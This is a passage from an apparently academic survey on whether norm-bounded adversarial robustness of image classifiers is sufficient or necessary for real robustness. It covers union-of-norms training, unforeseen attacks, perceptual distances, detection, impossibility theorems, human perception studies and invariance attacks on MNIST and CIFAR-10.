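If robustness in one norm does not carry over to others, a classifier can be trained for each norm directly. The simplest methods run a separate attack in each norm and train on the strongest result or on all of them. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) combines the attacks into one search. At every step, the search tries L∞, L2 and L1 moves from the current image, brings each result back into its own ball, and keeps the one with the highest loss.

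On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, the resulting network classified 47.0% of images correctly under all the attacks, compared with 40.6% for the best of the simpler methods and 15.6% for training on L∞ alone. It was slightly less accurate than the network trained on L∞ alone, both under L∞ attacks (48.0% against 50.7%) and on clean images (81.1% against 83.3%). On MNIST the method also had the best combined score, 58.4% against 42.1% for the simpler methods, but L∞ accuracy fell from 90.3% to 62.7%. The conflict between norms is therefore serious on MNIST but slight on CIFAR-10, at least at these budgets. This is some evidence against assuming that the trade-off theorem applies to all image data.

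Researchers are still improving on these results. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights, reports the best combined accuracy so far against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. Training on every norm may be unnecessary. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning on L1 and L∞ attacks also made a network robust to the norms in between.

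Papers do not all define "union" robustness the same way, so their scores need careful reading. Maini and colleagues count an image as correct only if it survives every attack, whereas *Generalist++* (2025) averages the L∞ and L2 scores. An average can hide a complete failure against one type of attack. One of Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST networks, trained on rotations and shifts, scored 94.6% against those and 0.0% against L∞ attacks. Its average is 47.3%, even though an attacker who can choose between the two will always succeed.

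Even the stricter score leaves out attackers who combine methods. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker use part of the budget for a rotation and the rest for L∞ noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both kinds of attack scored 65.7% when the attacker had to pick one for each image and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. On MNIST the score fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing L∞ and L1 noise on CIFAR-10 lowered the score much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

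The one-pixel shift of the black and white picture lies outside even the union of the three norm balls that Maini and colleagues used. Its L1 size is 96, eight times their L1 budget.

### Attacks that the defender did not train for

Defenders cannot list every attack in advance, so a fairer test of sufficiency is to train a classifier against changes bounded in one norm and then test it against quite different attacks. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built such a test for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of the large photograph collection ImageNet. Of its six attacks, one adds L1 noise, one warps the image, and one alters the coefficients that JPEG files use to store a compressed picture. The other three cover the image with fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise, which the attacker optimises to cause an error.

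Kang and colleagues ran each attack at six strengths, some high enough to make the changes plainly visible. To compare easy attacks with hard ones, they divided a network's total accuracy across the six strengths by the total for networks trained against that attack, and multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means that the network does as well against the attack as networks trained to resist it. They then averaged the scores for the six attacks.

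| L∞ training budget | Clean accuracy | Score against L∞ attacks | Average score against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Norm robustness clearly carried over to unforeseen attacks to some extent. Moderate L∞ training tripled the average score, and L2 training raised it to as much as 50.7, but even the best network scored only about half of what training for each attack would have achieved. Kang and colleagues say that existing defences provide "little robustness to unforeseen attacks", which is a harsh summary of these numbers.

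The lower rows are stronger evidence against sufficiency. Raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the L∞ score by 17 points but lowered the average for the other attacks by almost 5. Kang and colleagues interpret this as fitting L∞ at the expense of everything else. Lower clean accuracy may explain part of the drop, since clean accuracy and the average score both fell by about 11% of their values over that range. From 16/255 to 32/255, however, the average score fell by 15% and clean accuracy by only 5%. Whatever the cause, ranking these networks by L∞ robustness would have put some that did worse against the other attacks ahead of some that did better.

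*Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) points out that nobody has a good theory of which attacks a given defence will withstand, and that the few studies of unforeseen attacks have mostly considered imperceptible changes. One promising method penalises networks whose outputs vary too much in response to small changes, but a stronger penalty also lowers clean accuracy. *Generalist++* and *S2O* measure robustness to norms that defenders specify beforehand, while *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* has defenders keep training a model as new attacks appear. That is a sensible way to run a deployed system, but defenders would not need it if robustness to the old attacks were sufficient.

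### Replacing the norm with a better distance

Perhaps the problem is the use of pixel norms, and a distance closer to human judgement would work better. One candidate is the Wasserstein distance, which treats an image's brightness as material and measures the least work needed to rearrange one image into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. If the total brightness of a handwritten digit is scaled to 1, shifting the digit by one pixel gives a distance of 1, however sharp its edges are. Small shifts and distortions then count as small changes, as they should.

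But a Wasserstein ball has to be fairly large to include the shifts that Engstrom and colleagues tested, since a digit shifted by three pixels is at a Wasserstein distance of 3 from the original. Moving a quarter of the ink in a handwritten 1 an average of five pixels to form a bar at the top produces a 7 at a distance of only 1.25. A ball that includes the three-pixel shift would therefore also include a different digit, which is the same problem that arises with L2.

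In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) instead used a neural-network-based distance called Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS). To compare two images, LPIPS runs both through an image classifier, rescales the activity at each layer, and takes the Euclidean distance between the results. Laidlaw and colleagues asked online workers to judge how noticeable seven types of adversarial change were, and LPIPS agreed well with their answers across all seven. They then trained classifiers adversarially with LPIPS balls in place of norm balls.

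They tested the resulting network on ImageNet-100 against five attacks it had not been trained on: L∞ noise, L2 noise, changes to JPEG coefficients, spatial warping and recolouring. An image counted as correct only if the network withstood all five. Accuracy was 0.5% with L∞ training, 12.3% with L2 training and 32.5% with the perceptual method. This is a large improvement, but the best network still failed on about two-thirds of the images.

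The norm-bounded and spatial attacks were "unseen" only in that the network had not trained on them specifically. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the perceptual ball because it nearly contains these attacks, so the network had trained against a set that included most of what it would face. The result supports the previous section's argument that a ball covering more of the label-preserving set gives robustness to more of it. The experiment is weaker evidence about label-preserving changes outside the perceptual ball. For example, an attacker who pastes a conspicuous patch onto a picture of a dog makes a perceptible change, but the picture still shows a dog. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their threat model does not cover patches. It would also exclude the line that Gilmer and colleagues drew across a digit, because that change is perceptible too.

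Robustness inside the perceptual ball is not easy to obtain either. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack within that ball, which keeps its changes imperceptible, reduced the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4% accuracy.

The same objection will apply to any distance simple enough to write down in advance, because Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance that avoids it would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. LPIPS comes closer to avoiding it than pixel norms do because it uses a network that has already learned a good deal about images. But LPIPS also inherits that network's mistakes, so measuring robustness with it requires trusting one imperfect classifier to test another.

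## The argument that norm robustness is necessary

Many researchers who accept that norm robustness is not sufficient still hold that it is necessary. Their case rests on three premises:

1. Very small changes never alter the true label of an image.
2. A realistic attacker can usually make such changes.
3. A robust classifier must withstand whatever a realistic attacker can do.

If small changes always keep the label and attackers can make all of them, then the ball B lies inside S, the set of changed images that the classifier must get right, so norm robustness is logically necessary. If either condition holds only usually, the conclusion does not follow for the exceptions.

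### An empirical claim

Carlini and colleagues write that norm robustness does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but that a lack of it "will imply lack of robustness in more realistic threat models". They call this "almost certainly" true, a hedge that suits the empirical reading of "necessary". They give no premises, proof or experiment to support the claim.

Whether norm robustness is necessary depends on the realistic threat model. If the attacker can make small norm-bounded changes along with others, it is necessary by definition, because a robust classifier must withstand every change the attacker can make. If the attacker cannot make them, the claim that norm robustness is necessary needs evidence, and at least one trained network counts against it. An MNIST network that Tramèr and Boneh trained on rotations and shifts did well against those but failed completely against L∞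 attacks. That network is robust against an attacker who can only rotate and shift the image, even though it is not norm robust.

Carlini and colleagues presumably have in mind a more resourceful attacker, with many options that nobody listed in advance. The evidence gives their claim more support against this kind of attacker. In tests by Kang and colleagues, networks without any norm training did worst on average against unforeseen attacks, although more L∞ robustness did not always help. The claim is therefore plausible for networks with almost no norm robustness, but much less plausible as a rule that more is always needed.

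### Do very small changes keep the label?

*Lecture 9* (2019), a set of course notes on adversarial examples, calls it "arguably true" that all changes of small norm are meaningless. Taken literally, this cannot be true of every possible image. A long series of very small changes can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. If no single step altered the label, the last picture would still show a cat. The series must therefore include images whose label a tiny change alters, or images with no clear label.

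The premise has to be about the photographs that a classifier receives, most of which are presumably far from any such borderline. It also has to limit the size of the change. Changing each pixel value by 1/255 leaves the label correct for nearly any photograph, but changing each by 8/255 can make the label wrong for some CIFAR-10 images.

Even then, the true label of an altered image isn't obvious. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that an altered photograph probably no longer corresponds to any real scene, so there is no real object to determine its label. They assume, like most of the field, that the altered image keeps the original's label.

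### Attackers who cannot set pixels or see the model

To exploit a small change, an attacker must be able to set pixel values and know which ones to set. Someone who uploads an image file can set every pixel, but someone who alters a road sign cannot, because the camera, the angle and the light also affect the picture the classifier receives. *Lecture 9* explains that changes computed for a digital image often stop working when photographed. Attackers therefore simulate many angles and lighting conditions and search for a change that works across them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that direct access to the input is a common and often unstated assumption. If an attacker lacks that access, norm robustness is no longer logically necessary for security.

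Not knowing the model is a smaller obstacle for an attacker, who can still submit any image in the ball and can search for effective ones by attacking other models. Elsayed and colleagues computed changes that fooled ten networks at once and tried them on two networks they had left out, one of them adversarially trained. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. The same changes flipped upside down altered fewer than 1.5% of the predictions, so the pattern of the changes mattered, not just their size. But the budget was 32/255 or more, at least four times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and in the MNIST tests by Szegedy and colleagues, attacks seldom transferred between some pairs of networks. Keeping a model secret is therefore poor protection, though transfer does not help an attacker who cannot control the pixels.

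Norm robustness may matter even without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases, whereas a deliberate search may find it. This is a good reason to run the search when failures would be very harmful. But not every fault it finds is important, since some may never occur in use.

### Systems that may abstain

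A system can withstand an attack by withholding a label from the attacked image. For example, a content filter that sends suspicious pictures to a human reviewer may be secure even if it cannot classify them correctly. The filter would still fail the norm test, which requires the correct label for every image in the norm ball.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows that this way out is narrower than it looks. A detector, in his sense, is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε around an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects. (Without the condition on x itself, a detector could pass by rejecting everything.) From such a detector Tramèr constructs a classifier that always answers. Given an input z, which may be an attacked version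 of x, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, return its label.
2. If it rejects z, search the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input. If there is none, guess.

Suppose z is within ε/2 of x. The search will find an input that the detector accepts, because x is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. Any accepted input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector labels it correctly. The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2. Tramèr compares this to a result in coding theory that a code that can detect errors of a certain size can correct errors half as large. He also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, although the detector may reject more clean images.

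Nobody could use this classifier, because the search is intractable for a neural network. But it needs no training data beyond the detector's, and Tramèr argues that data limits robustness today more than computation does. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but not on new images. If he is right, a claim to have built a detector that implies a far better classifier than any known one deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have built the classifier itself.

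He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a more robust classifier than the best then available. One CIFAR-10 detector appeared to have a robust accuracy of 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. An MNIST detector reported success at an L2 distance of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

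| CIFAR-10 defences with proofs (L∞) | Proven robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detector at 8/255 | 37% |
| Classifier at 4/255 | 39% |
| Detector at 16/255 | 32% |
| Classifier at 8/255 | 33% |

Where the numbers come with proofs, they fit the factor of two closely.

A system that correctly labels clean images and rejects every attacked one is still a counterexample to strict necessity, because the reduction does not make the detector itself norm robust. Tramèr shows that such a system at ε can be turned into a norm-robust classifier at ε/2, ignoring computing time. Allowing a system to abstain therefore makes the problem easier by a factor of two in the budget, unless computing time matters more than he expects. His proof also requires a true distance, so it doesn't cover attacks such as conspicuous patches, whose size researchers usually measure in a way that violates the triangle inequality.

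### Theorems that robustness is unattainable

Some theorems seem to show that no classifier can be robust to small norm-bounded changes. Even if they are right, norm robustness could still be necessary for a robust classifier, in which case no robust classifier could exist.

The theorems also threaten the premise that small changes keep the label. Because they hold for every classifier, they hold for a perfect one. If a theorem guarantees that a perfect classifier gives some nearby image a different answer, then that image's true label is different, and the premise is false at that budget. This affects the argument only if the theorems apply to real photographs at the budgets in dispute.

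Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, treat an image as a point in a cube with one dimension for each of its n values. They consider any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The rest of the cube is then so large that, in high dimensions, nearly every point lies close to it. If one draws a random image from the class, the probability that the classifier mislabels it or that it has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε is at least

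1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and at ε = 0.5 the bound is then about 93%.

Real classes are nothing like that. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, whereas an image with independent, evenly distributed pixel values looks like static. Suppose a class of CIFAR-10-sized images were spread evenly over half of the range of each value, which is still far more spread out than a real class. U would then be 2 to the power 3,072, and the bound would be uninformative until ε reached about 18.4, or 37 times the standard L2 budget. For L∞ changes of 8/255, the bound is uninformative even if U = 1.

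Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that a high U can make a dataset relatively safe, and they call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the norm. They also found CIFAR-10 much harder to defend than MNIST digits enlarged to about the same number of pixel values, and suggest that CIFAR-10's more varied images lower the maximum robustness a classifier can reach.

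Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, avoid assumptions about density by counting every possible image equally. Their theorems cover any class that contains at most half of all possible images. For images of CIFAR-10 size, an attacker can move at least 97% of the images in such a class to another class by altering 85 of each image's 3,072 values. With 8-bit values, an L2 change of about 3.4 is also enough. The L2 theorem gives no guarantee for changes below about 1.6, so it does not cover the standard budget of 0.5.

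Counting every possible image equally also gives photographs almost no weight. Even within the class "cat", most members could be arrays of pixels that barely qualify as cats, and unsurprisingly small changes disqualify them. Dai and Gifford accept that their bounds also apply to people. Their example is a line drawing of a parachute, which changes few pixels but adds a recognisable object even to static. They conclude that a vision system aligned with human vision should not be robust to all small changes. This is a fair objection to the first premise at large budgets, but it has little bearing on a photograph of a cat with a budget of 8/255.

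Other researchers have tried to measure how far the theorems constrain actual datasets. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way to estimate from samples how much a small region of errors grows when one adds every point within ε of it. With a better search over possible regions, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) put the limit on CIFAR-10 robustness at 8/255 above 93.7%, up from about 82% with the earlier method. The best network falls about 20 points short of that, so this kind of geometry explains little of its weakness. The estimate doesn't guarantee that such a classifier can be learned. It also ignores the labels, which *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues are essential to finding the true limit.

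*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that in four standard image datasets, the distance between images of different classes is three to seven times the usual perturbation budget, apart from a handful of noisy examples. The balls around images of different classes therefore don't overlap, so some classifier can be right on all of them. This shows that the norm test is consistent on those images, but not that every image inside a ball deserves the label at its centre.

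Allowing the classifier to answer "don't know", which Shafahi and colleagues mention as a possible escape from their theorem, would help less than they suggest. By Tramèr's construction, a detector robust at 2ε yields a classifier robust at ε, so a limit on classifiers at ε also limits detectors at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper gives the second distance as ε/2, but the construction supports only 2ε.)

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, describe a task in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists, but learning the robust one takes an exponential amount of data. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 and other datasets also suggest that robust accuracy depends mainly on the amount of training data. They offer this need for data as an alternative to the view that no classifier can be both accurate and robust, which they reject because people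 usually are both.

### Human vision as an existence proof

Tramèr likewise calls human perception an existence proof of a robust classifier. But the true label of an altered image is whatever careful human viewers judge it to be, so those viewers cannot be wrong. Calling them robust inside a norm ball just repeats the premise that small changes keep the label. Human vision is a test of robustness only where people can make mistakes, for example when they have too little time.

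Elsayed and colleagues ran that test with 38 people. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and the viewer then chose between two classes such as cat and dog. Most viewers made more mistakes on images altered to fool networks than on clean ones, including 29 of 35 in the cat and dog sessions. In those sessions, 22 of 35 were also less accurate on the altered images than on images to which the same alteration had been added upside down. When neither option was correct, viewers chose the attacker's target more often than chance. People without a time limit generally still saw the original object.

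Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. With more time, the brain may use feedback connections that the networks lack, which would make unhurried viewers truly more robust. Or unhurried viewers may be just as vulnerable, but to attacks that computing on networks does not reveal. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) points out that nobody can run a gradient-based search on a brain, because human responses vary from trial to trial and supply no gradients. All the evidence for human robustness therefore comes from transferred attacks, and researchers would not accept a network's defence on that evidence alone.

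Researchers using better attacks have since found that people are more sensitive to small changes. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two nearly identical versions of a picture, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. With changes of 2/255 to 16/255, people chose the version the networks favoured roughly 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. However, people would fail the norm test only if a change made them mistake, for example, an elephant for a cat, and here they showed only a slight preference between two pictures of the elephant.

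Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) did produce such changes of category in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They computed alterations on adversarially trained networks and showed people the altered images for 200 milliseconds. At an L2 size of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category, and longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference. Alterations of the same size computed on ordinary networks had almost no effect, so earlier tests missed this weakness because they used ordinary networks.

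A change of size 30 is large, even for images with 150,528 values. It amounts to a typical change of about 20/255 per value, compared with about 2/255 for the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. If a careful viewer with unlimited time would also see the new category, then the correct label has changed and choosing the new category is not a mistake.

The best available comparison of people and networks at the standard L∞ budget is a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, who asked people to label CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their leading network. They estimate that people would score about 90% on attacked images, and attribute the remaining errors to images that no longer fit their original label. The attack targeted the network, not people, so the estimate somewhat overstates human robustness. Even so, the network scored about 74%, and images that no longer fit their label do not explain the gap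 of about 16 points.

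## Norm balls that contain images of another class

Norm robustness is not logically necessary for a robust classifier when the ball around an image contains an image of another class, as the number line example showed. How much this matters depends on how often such balls occur at the budgets researchers use. They are common for handwritten digits. There is less evidence for photographs, and much of it comes from budgets larger than the standard ones.

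### What people saw in altered images

Sharif and colleagues made two altered sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, with changes of about the same size. They designed one set to fool only a network and the other to fool people as well. Each participant saw 25 images, either all originals or all from one altered set, so nobody could compare an altered image with its original. Participants chose one of ten labels for each image. The three studies had 399 participants according to the full text, although the published abstract gives 299.

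For the L0 study, one team member edited digits by hand in a photo editor, using the network's predictions as a guide. For L2 and L∞, the team combined a gradient-based search with a measure of visual similarity, which they kept high for one set and low for the other.

| Images | Size of the change | Human accuracy on originals | Altered to fool only the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
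| MNIST, L0 | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

With digits, people were about as confident in their answers as with the originals, and the majority never chose the original digit. On CIFAR-10, their confidence fell from about 4.4 to 3 on a five-point scale, which suggests that many pictures had become hard to read without becoming clear pictures of something else. A classifier that keeps the original label on an unreadable picture isn't clearly wrong, but robustness doesn't require it to do so.

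The CIFAR-10 changes were also large. An L2 size of 6 is twelve times the standard budget, and an L∞ size of 0.1 is about three times the standard 8/255. Sharif and colleagues describe their thresholds as common in earlier work, but they chose the L2 threshold themselves because they found no accepted limit. They also acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds. Their study therefore gives little evidence about changes within the 8/255 budget.

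### Turning one digit into another

An invariance attack makes a small change that alters an image's true label and aims to leave the classifier's answer the same. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the vulnerability to this attack with a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Rounding blocks most L∞ changes, much like the threshold that Mądry and colleagues' network learned. But it also erases faint strokes that a person can see, so a 1 and an image that people read as a 4 can become identical.

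Their attack on MNIST needs no access to a classifier:

1. Take a test digit, say an 8, and collect the training digits of other classes.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize these by amounts that should not alter their labels, and find the version closest to the 8.
3. Change the 8 towards that version. Under L∞, each pixel moves towards its target by at most the budget. Under L0, the attack sorts the differing pixels into clusters and copies only some of them, using an image-generating network to judge which result looks most like the new digit.

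To find out whether the labels had really changed, Tramèr and colleagues, a team with the same five members, showed the results to 40 people. Each person labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the viewers agreed on a new label. By this count, the L0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, with an average change of 26 pixels. The L∞ attack succeeded on 21 with a budget of 0.3 and on 37 with 0.4. (The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 and 14 where its table has 55 and 21. The lower L0 figure fits the 70% rule better, since 34 of the 100 digits kept their label and 18 produced no consensus. The higher figures may count any image for which a new label was the most common answer.)

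One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, people saw a different digit in 88% of the altered images. This rate is less surprising given that changes of up to 0.5 per pixel are enough to turn any image a uniform grey.

Certified defences can guarantee the wrong label on these images. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a proven robust accuracy of 87% at a norm bound of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-altered digits, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof is valid, but it guarantees the original label throughout the ball, even for images that show a different digit.

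### Does more norm robustness bring more invariance errors?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that training for norm robustness makes invariance errors more common. The table compares each network's robust accuracy with how often it gave the new label when people agreed that the digit had changed.

| MNIST network | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
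|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| L2 adversarial training | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |
| L∞ adversarial training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS (rounds pixels to black or white) | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The two networks with high L∞ robustness agreed with people least. But L2 training also lowered agreement sharply while adding almost no L∞ robustness, so agreement does not simply fall as L∞ robustness rises. The samples are also small. At a budget of 0.3, people saw a new digit in only 21 images, so the ordinary network's 33% agreement is seven images. In the 2019 paper, a different ordinary network got all the L∞ images wrong, as did most of the robust networks.

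Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing networks that differ only in their training budget. They used L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, and the networks agreed with people less as the budget rose. A network trained at 0.2 was more prone to invariance errors at 0.3 than an ordinary network, even though its robust accuracy at 0.3 was only 6%. The norm test at 0.2 does not cover images 0.3 away, so it cannot have forced those errors, which means the network had learned to ignore more than its training required.

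A network can learn to ignore the difference between two digits and still classify the test set well. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an artificial task. One input value, x₁, is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. A second value, x₂, is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in general, but its sign nearly always matches the label in a curated dataset. A classifier that returns the sign of x₂ therefore has high accuracy on that dataset, even under L∞ changes of up to 0.99. But a change of that size can reverse the sign of x₁, and so the true label, without changing the classifier's answer. MNIST also has features like x₂, such as the number of bright pixels, which predicts an 8 fairly well in this dataset but presumably not in handwriting generally.

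This explanation suggests that varying the irrelevant features during training would help. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits before adding L∞ noise, and the resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an ordinary network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports more success from training on both kinds of adversarial example at once, with human labels for the invariance examples because the attack algorithm often mislabels them. The resulting networks were relatively robust to both kinds, so there is little reason to think that, in general, a classifier can't be.

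### Photographs

MNIST suits invariance attacks because a few strokes separate one digit from another and its usual L∞ bound is nearly ten times CIFAR-10's. Tramèr and colleagues expected photographs to show the same trade-off once networks became robust enough. In one ImageNet picture, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple through a change of L2 norm 19, while random noise of the same norm was imperceptible. A network robust to all changes of that size would have to classify the pineapple as a goldfinch. Any dataset with small objects has this problem at some L2 bound, since a small L2 change is enough to cover a small object. Tramèr and colleagues also cite an L∞ change of 16/255 that made a cat look like a shower-curtain print.

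Gaziv and colleagues found such changes in many directions around ordinary photographs. They could make people abandon the original category, as described earlier, and could also choose which category people saw instead. With changes of L2 size 30, people picked the intended category out of nine about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Moving a photograph the same distance towards a real picture of the intended category had no effect, so the result depended on the direction of the change.

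Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so the altered pictures were much closer to their originals than most other photographs are. The distances between dataset images in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* are therefore weak evidence of how near a picture of another class can be. But 30 is ten times the radius of 3 that researchers commonly use when training networks on such images, so the experiment doesn't show that balls of the usual size contain images of other classes.

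In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two pictures, one of a house and one of the sea, that had been attacked within the standard L∞ budget of 8/255. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience chose "road" for the house and "mountain" for the sea, as the network had. These two examples show that a change within this budget can alter the class people choose, but not how often it does.

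Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their leading CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack, which made it misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of those images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, or roughly 280, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. The remaining invalid images showed no clear object.

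For nearly 3% of the test set, the attack found an image within 8/255 that people took for something else. Norm robustness is therefore not strictly necessary at 8/255, the most widely used budget on CIFAR-10. The rate is uncertain because there were only three human raters, and they also made some mistakes on the unattacked versions, so a few of the images may have been unclear from the start. The true share could well be higher, since nobody checked the balls around the 7,371 images that the network got right.

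Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark. This raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, and their estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. Both human figures are based on the assumption that people would correctly label every attacked image that the network got right. The set of removed images is also specific to their network, because an attack on a different network would produce different images. Still, from these figures it seems that a network could improve a good deal on 74% before further gains on the norm test required many invariance errors.

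### Smaller budgets and budgets for each image

One reply is that these budgets are too large. Tramèr and colleagues write ε\*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. Norm robustness at x is necessary at any budget below ε\*(x), leaving aside images with no clear label. A single budget for a whole dataset must be below the smallest ε\*(x) of any image, so a few images with unusually small ε\*(x) weaken the test for all the others. Jacobsen and colleagues warn that a consistent radius may be hard to set even for MNIST, because some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others.

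Several training methods therefore give each image its own budget. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), the ideal budget is the radius of the largest ball around the image that contains no image of a different class. In practice, the method starts with the same budget for every image and adjusts each image's budget according to whether an attack on the current network succeeds. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) calls the exact distance to the boundary intractable and approximates it using a network already trained at 8/255. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) sets the budget by how vulnerable the network is at each training image.

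All three methods take the budget from a network's decision boundary rather than the true one. This is reasonable in training, where a badly chosen budget lowers accuracy, but it would be circular as a definition of robustness. Where the network is too sensitive, its boundary is too close, so the budget is too small for the test to detect the error. Where the network is too invariant, the budget is too large, and the test counts the error as robustness.

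Gaziv and colleagues found that changes computed on robust networks also altered what people saw, which gives some support to the idea that a sufficiently robust network might stand in for human judgement. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this idea more severely in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They generated 1,008 images, on each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classifiers' answers. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the images where its answer was one of the two options.

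When two classifiers give opposite answers and a person must side with one of them, the classifiers' average agreement with that person has to be 50%, so that figure sounds worse than it is. A more informative result comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to generate the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, whereas participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A budget based on a robust network's boundary would therefore be wrong for a fair number of images, at least among difficult ones like these.

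People could set the budgets themselves, but Sharif and colleagues point out that this might require human feedback on every image. Finding a class-changing image at distance 0.4 shows that ε\*(x) is at most 0.4, but failing to find one does not show that ε\*(x) is larger, because the search may have missed it. In the MNIST experiments, for example, the automatic attack changed the label of 37% of digits at a budget of 0.4, while a person with an image editor changed 88% at the same budget.

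It is still possible to choose a safe budget, meaning one whose ball contains no image of another class, such as 1/255 for a clear photograph, but this makes the test weaker. Finding the largest safe budget requires knowing the true boundary between classes. Even that budget would leave many harmless changes untested, because the ball extends equally far in every direction and the nearest image of another class limits it in all of them.

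### A threat function that depends on direction

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, address this last problem by replacing the ball with a shape that differs from image to image and reaches further in some directions than in others. They call a direction *unsafe* at x if moving far enough along it changes the true label. Their measure, Projected Displacement, assigns a change δ the threat

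d(x, δ) = max over unsafe directions u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u),

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves the image along u, and g(x, u) is the distance along u at which the label first changes. A threat of 1 means that the change has gone as far along some unsafe direction as it can without reaching another class.

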